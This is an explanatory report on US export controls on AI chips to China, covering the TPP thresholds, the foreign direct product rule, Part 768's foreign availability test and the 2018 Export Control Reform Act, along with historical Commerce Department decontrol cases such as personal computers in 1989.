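# When foreign availability makes unilateral controls on computing power futile

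## What does it mean for a control on computing power to be futile?

An export control is a legal restriction on sending goods, software or technical knowledge out of a country. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to limit China's access to AI chips, the processors on which developers train and run artificial intelligence models. The controls on the chips themselves are largely unilateral, meaning that other countries that might supply substitutes have not imposed matching restrictions. If Chinese companies can get equally useful computing power from another supplier, the controls take sales from American firms without reducing China's access to computing power. Judging whether that has happened requires some calculations about chips and a decision about what the control was for.

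### Licences and the agency that grants them

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular transaction, covering a specific item, buyer and use. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on licences for most civilian goods and for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Arms fall mostly under separate State Department rules, according to BIS. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can also require a licence when a controlled item moves from one foreign country to another or changes hands inside a foreign country.

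A licence requirement is not in itself a ban. BIS weighs some applications case by case and reviews others under a presumption of denial, which comes close to a ban in practice. For AI chips, much depends on the destination. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, and BIS has normally applied the presumption of denial to that group.

The official reason for controlling AI chips is military. BIS (2023) argued that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants the models to surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies. Computing power is also a practical target for controls. *Beyond Chips*, from the American Action Forum, points out that China has plenty of data, factories and engineers, whereas computing power is scarce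 and comes through a supply chain that governments can police. Drawing on Stanford's AI Index, it puts US firms' share of the world's AI computing capacity at 96 percent in the last quarter of 2025, with Nvidia alone at 67 percent.

### Which chips count

To decide which chips need a licence BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. These operations make up most of what a neural network does when it runs. The factor of 2 follows the industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of bits used to represent each number being multiplied.

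Nvidia's H200, a 2024 chip that has been at the centre of the argument over sales to China, contains the same logic die as the older H100, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Lockwood's *peak FLOPS* calculates the H100's speed from its parts. The chip has 528 tensor cores, the units that do matrix arithmetic, and each performs 512 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle at 16 bits. At 1.83 billion cycles a second, that comes to about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second. Each counts as two operations, so the total is roughly 989 trillion operations a second, and multiplying by 16 bits gives a TPP of about 15,830. Tom's Hardware, in *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*, starts from a rated speed of 989.5 trillion operations a second and gets 15,832.

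The definition keeps a chip's TPP from depending on which speed its maker quotes. Chips usually run faster on shorter numbers, but TPP multiplies speed by bit length, which cancels the gain. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits has the same TPP, 4,800, as one that does 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. Nvidia's datasheets also quote a doubled speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips values that are zero, but BIS counts only dense arithmetic.

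A data-centre chip falls into the most tightly controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 therefore falls into this class if its die is smaller than about 270 square millimetres. The H200's TPP is more than three times the higher threshold and almost ten times the lower one.

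Two chips with the same TPP may be poor substitutes for each other, because TPP leaves out much that buyers care about. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, usually limits how fast a trained model runs. Software matters too, and IFP reports that unreliable software makes Huawei's chips weaker in use than their specifications suggest.

### When a foreign product is really foreign

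A chip made outside the United States can still be subject to US export controls. Under the foreign direct product rule, described in BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made abroad falls under the EAR if it is the "direct product" of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where a major component is itself such a product. BIS counts any equipment used in any stage of production, including testing, as a "major component". Since three of the five leading makers of chipmaking equipment are American, the rule can cover a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes to a Chinese company's design. Whether the chip then needs a licence depends on its classification, destination and buyer. The rule is most effective against companies that would suffer if they lost American customers or suppliers. A Chinese factory that already owns American machines and sells to a Chinese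 buyer has much less to fear, even if the rule covers its chips. A substitute may therefore be beyond US reach in law, because no relevant American technology went into it, or only in practice, because its maker has little to fear from breaking the rule.

### The chip controls, 2022 to 2026

- October 2022: BIS imposed licence requirements on advanced AI chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment bound for China.
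- October 2023: BIS simplified the chip thresholds and widened the controls to more destinations, with a presumption of denial for companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese.
- December 2024: BIS issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which extended the foreign direct product rule and tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip.
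- January 2025: BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, laid out a worldwide licensing system for chips and a control on the weights of certain AI models, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. In May 2025, under a new administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.
- January 2026: With BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
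- November 2026: BIS restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips in data centres abroad. It also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert.

### Foreign availability and smuggling

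Foreign availability means that a buyer can get a controlled item, or one of comparable quality, from a non-US source in quantities large enough to make the US control ineffective. Export regulations long ago set a four-part test for it, and concern about it arose as soon as the chip controls appeared. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American chips. BIS answered in 2023 that it "shares concerns" about unilateral controls that put US companies at a disadvantage, and that it meant to keep the controls as focused as possible. The controls on supercomputers and chipmaking still partly reflect the idea, because BIS provides separately for licence applications when an uncontrolled foreign-made item performs the same function.

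Chinese companies can make a substitute themselves, as Huawei does with its Ascend chips, or buy one from a third country whose government has no equivalent control. Under BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, an item is available to a country that produces it or can obtain it from a third country.

A Chinese developer can also rent computing power, sending its work over a network to a data centre in Singapore, for example, and receiving the results without ever possessing a chip. The regulatory definition fits renting awkwardly because it covers items, while the developer is getting a service from abroad, and the chips that provide it may well be American. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported on Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of selling Chinese firms remote access to US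 chips.

Smuggling differs from foreign availability because it brings American chips to buyers who may not lawfully have them. Introl's *Trump Lets Nvidia Sell H200 Chips to China for 25% Revenue Cut*, a vendor's blog post, mentions a US Justice Department case against a $160 million network that relabelled Nvidia chips under another name. Governments respond to smuggling with tracking and prosecution, which do not stop a lawful foreign competitor from selling its own chips. Enough smuggling can make a control ineffective. But widespread smuggling is also evidence that foreign substitutes fall short, since few buyers would pay a premium and take a legal risk for a chip if they could buy an equally good one openly.

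Whether renting computing power is a lawful alternative or evasion depends on the rules in force at the time. BIS (2026) presented its November rule as a way to stop companies circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Large-scale renting that needs a licence under that rule is now evasion if it goes ahead without one. The earlier legal position is less clear, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the status of earlier arrangements "contestable".

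### Futile, costly or counterproductive

Judging a control means comparing what the target can do with and without it. A futile control makes no difference to what the target can do. A costly control lets the target reach the same place, but later or at a higher price. "Costly" here refers to costs for the target, not to American exporters' lost sales. A counterproductive control leaves the target stronger than it would otherwise have been.

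In December 2025, IFP estimated that with no AI chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. With unrestricted H200 sales, the ratio would fall to between 6.7 and 1.2. On those figures, a ban on the H200 is far from futile. But this result depends heavily on Chinese factories being unable to meet Chinese demand. IFP expected China's output of AI chips in 2026 to be 1 to 2 percent of American production, so nearly every imported chip would add to China's total. If Chinese factories could make as many comparable chips as their customers wanted, imported H200s would mostly replace domestic chips, and the ban would change little except whose chips China used.

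If Washington instead banned only Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and allowed exports of the H200, IFP estimates that Chinese laboratories could build training supercomputers as capable as American ones for about 50 percent more money. The extra cost might not stop them, because the Chinese government could pay part of it, and IFP thinks it probably would.

A chip ban could be counterproductive by giving Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have to win from Nvidia. IFP doubts that allowing sales would make much difference, because Beijing already steers buyers towards domestic chips and had banned imports of some downgraded Nvidia models. A control can also be costly at first and become counterproductive later if the protected industry matures.

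### Purpose and time horizon

Reaching any of these verdicts requires knowing what the control is supposed to achieve, and the stated purpose of the chip controls has changed. In 2023 BIS wrote mainly of keeping critical technology from China's military. In its January 2026 rule, it instead emphasized ensuring that the destination country's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. The November 2026 announcement adds the worldwide adoption of American technology as a goal.

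The threshold for failure depends on the control's purpose. If a foreign supplier could sell China 10,000 good AI chips a year, that might be ample for a weapons laboratory with modest needs, and a control meant to deny the laboratory computing power would have failed. The same supply would not defeat a control meant to preserve an American lead in total computing power, because it is small next to the 230,000 Nvidia chips that Colossus, the data-centre complex of the American company xAI, held in June 2025. If the aim is to have the world build on American technology, a foreign competitor that wins customers in other countries does damage even if China gains no computing power.

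Whether a control is futile also depends on the period over which it is judged. The American Action Forum argues that COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated controls on communist countries during the Cold War, delayed the acquisition of technology but did not prevent it. It concludes that policymakers should treat chip controls as a way to slow China. The value of a delay depends on how quickly the technology ages. IFP found that developers have trained frontier models on each recent generation of AI chips for about four years, and that Huawei did not plan to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. Withholding the H200 until then would have kept it from China for most of its useful life in frontier training. Over ten years, that gain matters less, and the pace at which Huawei and its suppliers improve matters more.

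## How does US export law test for foreign substitutes?

Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations contains a procedure for deciding whether foreign substitutes have made an export control ineffective. If they have, the Commerce Department must lift the control or approve the disputed licence, unless the president intervenes. The procedure dates from the Cold War and is still in force, but it covers only national security controls. The United States formally controls AI chips on other grounds, so an exporter such as Nvidia almost certainly could not use Part 768 to challenge those controls, however good Huawei's chips became.

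### From a recommendation to a duty

The Export Control Act of 1949 gave the executive branch wide freedom to decide what to control, with almost no review by the courts. Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* describes how Congress began to limit that freedom in 1969, when it wanted to promote trade as well as protect technology. That year's Export Administration Act was the first statute in which Congress recommended that officials consider foreign availability when deciding on licences. The Nixon administration, however, opposed relaxing national security controls unilaterally and preferred to offer the Soviet Union partial relaxation in return for changes in Soviet behaviour.

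Congress turned the recommendation into a prohibition in Section 103 of the *Export Administration Amendments of 1977*. The president could no longer impose a national security control on goods that he had determined were available without restriction abroad, in significant quantities and of comparable quality. He could make an exception if he had adequate evidence that lifting the control would harm national security, but he then had to describe the evidence to Congress and open negotiations with the supplying governments to end the foreign supply. The prohibition applied only after the president had determined that the goods were available, and Section 103 gave exporters no way to demand a determination and set no deadline for one.

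The *Export Administration Act of 1979* replaced the 1969 Act, and two of its provisions, as later amended, closed these gaps. Section 5(f) let a company allege foreign availability and obtain a decision by a fixed date. Section 5(h) gave a similar power to technical advisory committees, which advise the government on controls in particular technical fields. The 1977 test had required only a "significant" foreign supply, but the later test required enough to make the American control ineffective.

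Part 768 implements those two provisions. Most of its text dates from 1996, and its list of "controlled countries", the adversaries for which the strictest rules apply, is outdated. The list includes China and Russia, but also Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania, which have all since joined NATO.

### The four criteria

A foreign item must meet four criteria, and BIS gives examples of the evidence it has found useful for each.

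| Criterion | Definition | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Available-in-fact | The country makes the item or can get it from a third country | Sales receipts, shipping documents, local advertisements, a display at a trade fair |
| Non-US source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | Parts lists, schematics, a report that the maker has no financial or administrative link to a US company |
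| Sufficient quantity | There is enough of the item to make the control, or the denial of a licence, ineffective in achieving its purpose | Serial production, spare factory capacity, foreign inventories, an expert estimate of the country's needs |
| Comparable quality | The item has the characteristics specified in the US control list and is alike in other key respects | A sample, operating manuals, users' records, a comparison by an independent laboratory |

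BIS usually wants several kinds of evidence for each criterion, and some of it can be quite indirect. For example, if a country is not trying to buy an item in the West, BIS counts that as evidence that the country already has enough. BIS also counts civilian use of the item abroad, presumably because a government short of a militarily useful product would reserve it for its armed forces.

To decide whether a foreign item is of comparable quality, BIS compares function, technological approach, performance thresholds, maintainability, service life and any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control. For an AI chip, those other attributes could include memory bandwidth and software, so a foreign chip could match an American one on total processing performance (TPP) and still not count as comparable.

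A claimant should report how far the foreign product is based on US technology and list any controlled US parts in it, with their value. A product sold under a foreign brand may depend on suppliers that the US government can still control.

The definition of sufficient quantity changes when the destination is a controlled country such as China. The supply is then sufficient if it meets the country's *military* needs, so that American exports would not contribute significantly to its military potential. Civilian demand does not count. If China's armed forces needed 500 machine tools of a certain type and Chinese factories could make 600, the supply would be sufficient even if civilian manufacturers wanted another 50,000.

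This makes foreign availability much easier to establish than a test based on the whole market would. It suits a control meant only to weaken an adversary's armed forces, but the size of the military need for AI chips is in dispute. If the armed forces need chips only to run weapons simulations and analyse surveillance images, a modest domestic supply might be enough. But BIS argued in 2023 that advanced AI models have military value. On that view, military needs include the computing power to train such models, and the sufficient quantity could be close to total demand from China's AI industry. Part 768 has no rule for choosing between these interpretations.

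### How a case proceeds

A company can ask for an assessment of a single licence BIS has denied, or for the removal of the control altogether. Suppose BIS refuses to let an American company sell 20 precision lathes to a Chinese factory, and the company knows that a maker in a third country sells similar lathes to China. The company then has 90 days after the denial to submit its evidence, which must concern that export. If it wins, the Commerce Secretary approves only the sale of those 20 lathes.

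The company would request a decontrol assessment to free such lathes from the licence requirement for everyone. Any party can request one at any time. The Secretary can also start one, as can an advisory committee for items within its expertise. If the Secretary decontrols an item, similar but less sophisticated items also lose their national security controls. Companies cannot get the same result through many individual cases, because the Secretary will not approve a denied licence if the approval would itself make the control ineffective.

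BIS first checks whether the evidence is strong enough to justify an assessment. If it is, BIS announces the case in the Federal Register and collects information from the Defense and State Departments, the intelligence agencies, industry and foreign governments. The Secretary has four months to decide a case brought by a company, and must tell the company the outcome and send a notice for publication within five months. Cases from advisory committees have a 90-day limit, while those the Secretary starts have none. The four months begin only when BIS accepts that the evidence is sufficient, and Part 768 sets no deadline for that initial check, which leaves some room for delay. Review by COCOM members could add up to four more months.

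A company that loses can appeal within the department. A finding is not necessarily permanent, since BIS can recommend changing the control if a foreign supply later appears or disappears.

### The national security override

Even after a finding of foreign availability, the president can keep the control by deciding that its absence would harm national security. This decision is called a national security override, and nobody can appeal it. In cases under section 5(f), the government must publish the president's reasons and an estimate of the economic impact.

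An override lasts six months, during which the government must negotiate with the countries supplying the substitute to end that supply. The president can extend the override by up to twelve months, but only by certifying to Congress that the negotiations are making progress and determining that the control is still needed. When the negotiations end, BIS may keep the control only to the extent that the talks have eliminated the foreign supply. If they have succeeded, American companies no longer need a licence to export the item to the countries that agreed to cooperate.

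Under Part 768, the president can keep a unilateral control on an item with an adequate foreign substitute for at most 18 months, unless negotiations persuade other governments to adopt the control too. The 1977 amendments also required negotiations, but section 103 set no deadline for them to succeed. Even 18 months would be a substantial delay for AI chips, since IFP found that developers train frontier models on each chip generation for about four years.

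The requirement to negotiate makes most sense if the substitute comes from a third country, whose government might agree to stop its sale. If China makes its own substitute, the US would have to persuade the Chinese government to deny Chinese buyers a Chinese product. Part 768 counts a country's own production as availability but has no separate override procedure for it. Read literally, Part 768 would let an override of a finding based on Chinese production last 18 months at most, after which BIS would have to lift the control.

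### Is Part 768 still binding?

According to the notes in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 repealed all but three sections of the 1979 Act, the statute behind Part 768. The remaining sections cover violations of multilateral controls and the proliferation of missiles and of chemical and biological weapons. Before the repeal, presidents had been using emergency powers to keep the 1979 Act in effect.

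The regulations survived because the 2018 Act also contained a savings clause, which FindLaw reproduces under the title *Transition provisions*. The clause keeps rules that were in effect on 13 August 2018 in force until the government modifies or revokes them. Part 768 was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026, and it still referred to the repealed sections 5(f) and 5(h).

BIS still has to follow Part 768 where it applies, but it could abolish the procedure at short notice because the 2018 Act exempts export control rules from the usual requirement to invite public comment. BIS relied on that exemption when it changed the chip rules in January 2026. Before 2018, BIS would still have had a statutory duty to decide foreign availability cases even if it had abolished Part 768. Today no statute requires the four-month deadline, the time limit on overrides or decontrol itself.

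### The legal grounds for controlling AI chips

Every item on the Commerce Control List has one or more official reasons for control. BIS added AI chips and the computers that contain them in October 2022, citing regional stability and anti-terrorism, according to a law firm's *New Export Control Rules Target China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. BIS did not cite national security, the reason that matters for Part 768.

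The licence requirement for the most powerful chips is in § 742.6 of the EAR, *Regional stability*, which describes its controls as "in support of U.S. foreign policy" (eCFR). BIS confirmed in June 2026 that the requirement still applied. The agency's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had left exporters unsure whether older restrictions on Chinese-owned companies were still in force, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

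An exporter could argue that Part 768 covers the chip controls even though they are not labeled national security controls. Part 768 applies to items controlled for national security "purposes", and BIS often cites national security when it explains the chip rules. In January 2026, for instance, BIS called its new review policy necessary to ensure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI.

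The more natural reading is that Part 768 refers to the official reason for control. The EAR treats national security and regional stability as separate grounds, and some items are subject to both. In a rule covering semiconductor, quantum and 3D-printing items, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a worldwide licence requirement on each ground. It would have had little reason to add both if every control with a security rationale already counted as a national security control.

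Even if an exporter won a finding of foreign availability under Part 768, it would gain little, because the finding removes only the national security control. The Secretary approves a denied licence only if there is no foreign policy reason to refuse it, and Part 768 does not cover how a finding affects foreign policy controls. AI chips would still need a licence for regional stability reasons, and BIS could refuse it for those reasons.

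The 1979 Act also gave exporters some protection against foreign policy controls, which expired after a year unless the president extended them (U.S. Code, 1994). Section 6(h) of the Act dealt with foreign availability for these controls. According to a note in the U.S. Code, a presidential order that exempted encryption products from the foreign availability test cites section 6(h) along with the Act's other provisions on the subject. An exporter of AI chips would have had a better case under section 6(h) than under Part 768, but Congress repealed section 6(h) in 2018 along with most of the Act.

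### What the 2018 Act requires instead

The 2018 Act still provides for foreign availability assessments, but in much looser terms. The Commerce Secretary must establish a process for determining whether a foreign item is comparable in quality to a controlled one and available in sufficient quantities to make the control ineffective (50 U.S.C. § 4813(a)(6)). The process must include "a mechanism to address that disparity".

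This requirement covers any item controlled under the Act, whatever the official reason for the control, so it includes AI chips. But the Act sets no deadline, gives exporters no right to start a case, and does not define the mechanism. BIS could address the disparity by lifting the control, negotiating with the foreign supplier's government or, if the substitute depends on American technology, trying to extend US controls to it.

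Part 768 cannot fully satisfy the requirement because it leaves out foreign policy controls. An exporter could reasonably ask BIS to establish a broader process, and the Act's wording would support the request. BIS cites the whole list of powers and duties that contains this requirement as part of the legal authority for its January 2026 rule. But the Act would not require BIS to relax the chip controls if an assessment under the broader process found that Chinese chips were an adequate substitute.

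Congress also stated a general policy on unilateral controls. In § 4811(5) of the U.S. Code, it described multilateral controls as the most effective kind and called for coordination with the international export control regimes. In § 4811(6), it said that unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective at keeping those items from buyers, and that the government should use unilateral controls only to protect specific national security and foreign policy interests.

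These statements give BIS wide discretion. The policy section does not define "widely available", a less effective control may still be worth having, and BIS can usually name a specific security interest that a control protects. An exporter might have a stronger argument under § 4811(11), which allows the government to use its powers under the Act only to further all ten of the preceding policies. The exporter could argue that a control defeated by foreign supply violates the policy on unilateral controls. But the ten policies also include preserving American military superiority and technological leadership, and BIS could defend the control on those grounds. The Act also requires the president to seek other governments' cooperation in imposing similar controls, but a president who tries and fails has met that requirement and can keep the control.

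Under the Act's licensing rules, in the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls*, the government must deny an application if the export would do significant harm to the US defence industrial base, for example by making an American product scarcer when the Defense Department is likely to need it. But the rules do not require the government to approve an export when the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere.

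### The three-year point for emerging technologies

A separate part of the Act, § 4817, covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The president must set up a process, involving several agencies, to identify them. The U.S. Code lists three matters that this process must take into account:

- the development of the technologies in foreign countries;
- the effect that controls may have on their development in the United States;
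- the effectiveness of controls in limiting their spread abroad.

The process must also include a public comment period. The BIS division that assesses these technologies considers foreign availability along with technical maturity, American leadership and supply chains.

Once the government identifies a technology, the State Department must propose it for control by the relevant international regime. If the regime does not add the technology to its list within three years, the head of the responsible US agency "may determine" whether national security concerns justify continuing the unilateral control. The control does not expire at that point, and the wording does not clearly require the agency to review it.

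Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies* traces the three-year period to a special series of control list entries that BIS created in 2012. BIS could use the series to quickly control a previously uncontrolled item, provided that the government worked to make the control multilateral within three years.

Section 4817 applies only to technologies that the government has identified through this process. For its January 2026 chip rule, BIS relied instead on its general powers under §§ 4812 and 4813. If the chip controls had come under § 4817, and the State Department had proposed them to an international regime as soon as BIS imposed them, the three years would have ended in October 2025. BIS could then have decided to keep the controls without finding that they were still effective.

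### Case-by-case review when a foreign item does the same job

The most direct reference to foreign substitutes in the current rules on advanced computing and chipmaking is § 744.23(d)(3)(ii) of the EAR. It belongs to a set of controls on end uses connected with supercomputers, advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Under these controls, whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the buyer intends to do with the item. For example, an exporter might need a licence to supply an ordinary component for a Chinese supercomputer, even if it could send the same component to a Chinese office without one.

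Under this provision, BIS reviews an application case by case if a foreign-made item performs the same function and does not itself need a licence under § 744.23. This is easier to show than foreign availability under Part 768, because the exporter does not have to prove that the foreign item is of comparable quality, that China can obtain it or that there is enough of it. A foreign component that did the same job more slowly might qualify, but a foreign product that needs a licence under § 744.23, perhaps because of the foreign direct product rule, would not.

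The exporter also gains much less by showing foreign availability in a case-by-case review. BIS can still deny the licence, and even if it grants one, other exporters remain subject to the same requirement.

The provision does little for AI chips, because § 742.6 has its own review policy for them. Under the January 2026 rule, if a chip application meets the criteria of more than one policy, the one in § 742.6 prevails. That policy allows case-by-case review for direct exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 falls within both limits. More powerful chips remain under a presumption of denial, which a company could not avoid by showing that Huawei makes an equally fast chip.

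To obtain case-by-case review, exporters of the H200 must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers, and that total shipments to China and Macau will be no more than half of those to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also check the chips' specifications before export, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. In its summary of these conditions, BIS does not mention whether China can get an equivalent chip from another supplier. BIS can consider this when it decides an application, but the rule does not require it to.

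### A duty to decontrol or a factor to weigh

The outcome of a case can depend on whether foreign availability requires BIS to lift a control or is only one factor in its decision. Suppose a Chinese factory makes a component as well as any American company, in quantities that cover the needs of China's armed forces. If the American version were subject only to a national security control, Part 768 would require BIS to lift it, after a delay of up to 18 months if the president used an override. If the American version needed a licence only under § 744.23, the exporter would get a case-by-case review because of the Chinese component. BIS could then refuse the licence because it distrusted the buyer, even if the refusal would not stop the project.

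Views on whether the law should require decontrol or leave it to officials' discretion tend to follow a broader disagreement about export controls. The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* says one side believes that damage to American industry can itself weaken national security. The other side holds that security concerns must come first and that controls can work against hostile states. A duty to decontrol appeals more to the first group because it protects American companies from losing sales for no benefit. Discretion lets officials act on intelligence about a particular buyer, or keep a control that still slows an adversary.

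If BIS had to lift a control on AI chips once China could meet its military needs without US exports, it might have to do so while the control still constrained the rest of the country. Chinese factories might be able to supply the armed forces years before they could supply everyone else. The present rules avoid that risk by leaving the decision to BIS. But they also let BIS keep a futile control indefinitely, because a chip exporter has no reliable way to make it assess foreign competition.

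## What happened when the test was used?

Two of the first nine foreign availability assessments that the Commerce Department completed led it to remove a control because of foreign supply. The nine took 16 months on average, partly because Commerce hesitated to publish findings that the Defense Department opposed. Later assessments led Commerce to lift controls on two important products, personal computers in 1989 and plasma etching tools for chipmaking in 2015 and 2016. The government also relaxed many controls without using the procedure, so the procedure's practical value is open to dispute.

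### The foreign availability office and its first cases

The Commerce Department created a foreign availability division in 1983 and, on instructions from Congress, made it the Office of Foreign Availability in November 1985. The best record of the early work is *Export Controls* (1988), a review by Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO). The new office had a budget of about $1.2 million for fiscal 1987 and a staff of 19 that May. Its analysts collected product brochures, questioned manufacturers, went to trade fairs and foreign factories, and read intelligence reports.

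By July 1987, Commerce had begun 35 formal assessments, the kind that could lead directly to decontrol. It had completed nine.

| Outcome | Cases | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Decontrol because of foreign availability | 2 | Automatic wafer saws; uncooled infrared laser detectors |
| Existing rules turned out not to require a licence | 3 | Floppy disks; two types of spectrometer |
| No foreign availability | 4 | Mask alignment systems; Winchester disk drives; aerial film; digital office switching systems |

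GAO counted a case as complete only once Commerce had published its decision. Commerce said it had completed 24 assessments for decontrol, because its office counted a case as complete when the file went to senior officials for approval. GAO's count is more relevant to exporters, who gained nothing until the decision was published.

The pace picked up slightly in the following months. By January 1988, Commerce had also decontrolled some ship propellers and a herbicide. It had also lifted controls on trade within the West in certain jig grinders (precision machine tools) and wire bonders (machines that connect chips to their packages).

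These changes were small relative to the licensing system, which received 122,606 applications for individual licences in fiscal 1985, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* (1987). In the sample the expert panel examined, two-thirds were for items of so little military importance that COCOM members could ship them to China without the committee's prior approval. Congress had strengthened the foreign availability provisions in 1985 to shorten the control list, but GAO told Congress in March 1987 that the list had not been shortened as intended (*Implementation of the Foreign Availability Provisions of the Export Administration Act*).

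Companies were slow to use the procedure. Only ten of the 35 assessments began with an industry submission, and seven of those ten started after March 1987, when Commerce finished decontrolling wafer saws. Company officials told GAO that industry would not use the programme actively unless it produced results.

### How the Defense Department contested findings

Commerce's standard at the time was to decide a case within 90 days. The quickest of the nine completed cases took six months and the slowest took 28, while one unfinished case had been open for almost four years. Gathering evidence and writing a draft took longest, with a median of seven months. Defense usually sent its first comments within a month or two, but a case could then stall for years. Ten cases were still open in July 1987 after Commerce had drafted a finding of foreign availability and Defense had replied. Five of them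 had been waiting at least six months since the reply, including one that had been waiting more than three years.

The law required Commerce only to consult Defense, but GAO concluded that Commerce was reluctant to publish a finding over Defense's objections. Commerce denied this and said it was giving Defense's evidence proper consideration. Commerce officials also told GAO that Defense often disputed findings that foreign substitutes existed but had never disputed a finding that they did not. Delays therefore mainly affected cases that exporters were winning.

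Defense could also ask the president for a national security override. It did so in four cases, and the White House took four months to consider them. In June 1987 President Reagan declined to override the findings on jig grinders, wire bonders and 16-bit microcomputers, and the national security adviser told Commerce to start decontrolling all three. According to Commerce, Defense then asked for the decision to be reconsidered. It also produced new information that it said disproved the finding on wire bonders. Commerce did not publish that finding until September, and it did not publish the one on jig grinders until December.

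Commerce and Defense could not agree on how to share documents. Commerce invited Defense to read its files at Commerce's offices but refused to photocopy whole case files. Defense said it lacked the staff to go and read them, and it did not hand over its own evidence either. The Energy Department, by contrast, sent people to copy an entire safe full of material on foreign computers.

Even an uncontested finding did not immediately open the Soviet market. Commerce could lift controls on sales within the West on its own, but it sought COCOM's agreement before lifting them for the Soviet bloc. It published its finding on wafer saws in July 1986 and lifted the licence requirement for Western buyers six days later. Clearing sales to the Soviet bloc took another eight months, including two months to get instructions to the American delegation because Commerce and Defense disagreed.

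### Who had to prove what

The foreign manufacturer and the Soviet buyer were best placed to prove foreign availability, but neither was likely to help. Commerce told GAO that it never had complete information. Commerce partly made up for this by relaxing one of the four criteria in practice. If it searched its licensing records, asked American manufacturers and found no clear evidence that a product contained controlled US parts, it treated the product as having a non-US source.

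That put the burden of proof on anyone who thought the product did contain such parts, and Defense was poorly prepared to meet it. In the two disputed cases GAO examined, Defense relied mainly on its engineers' general knowledge and on technical consultants. GAO found Defense's evidence generally inconclusive, but did not judge whether Commerce's findings were correct.

The Pentagon's broader case for controls had a similar gap. A study it sponsored in 1985 estimated that the Soviet Union would have saved $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year if the United States had approved 79 rejected licence applications involving advanced technology. The National Academies panel objected that the study had not checked whether the Soviets could get the technology some other way. If another country would have sold them the same machine, refusing the American licence might have cost them little or nothing.

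### Personal computers, 1989

On 18 July 1989, Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher announced that American companies would no longer need special licences to sell AT-class personal computers to non-communist countries. The United States would also ask COCOM to free sales to the Soviet bloc. AT-class machines were comparable to IBM's PC AT, and most used Intel's 80286 processor. The Christian Science Monitor's *US Eases Curbs on Computer Exports to East Bloc* (1989) lists the Apple Macintosh Plus among the other models covered. The newly freed machines were ten times as powerful as those companies could already ship without special approval, according to Time's *O.K. to Log On, Comrades*, but computers with Intel's faster 80386 remained under strict control.

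Commerce had found suppliers in 11 countries selling similar computers and had evidence that factories in Hungary and Czechoslovakia were assembling them. A Commerce official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Raps Easing of Computer Curbs to Soviets* (1989) said that if the East Bloc was making the machines, "it's silly to recommend against U.S. sales to Eastern Europe."

Defense Secretary Dick Cheney publicly attacked the decision the next day. "It gives them significant capabilities they do not now possess," he said. Current and former Pentagon officials argued that the Soviets could link large numbers of the machines into networks, which would help with military research, logistics and communications. One former official said American forces used the Apple II, a much simpler computer, to plan targets for tactical nuclear weapons in Europe.

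Cheney's claim and Commerce's finding are hard to reconcile, unless the dispute was about quantity. The assembly of AT-class machines in Hungary proves that the bloc could get them, but not that it could get enough to equip large networks. The published accounts include Commerce's evidence on how many countries supplied the computers, but no estimate of how many computers those countries could deliver.

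By issuing a finding of foreign availability, Mosbacher could also act without the Defense Department's approval, which a formal change of policy would have required. During an 18-month review by several agencies, the department had repeatedly argued against lifting the restrictions. The White House said President Bush supported Mosbacher.

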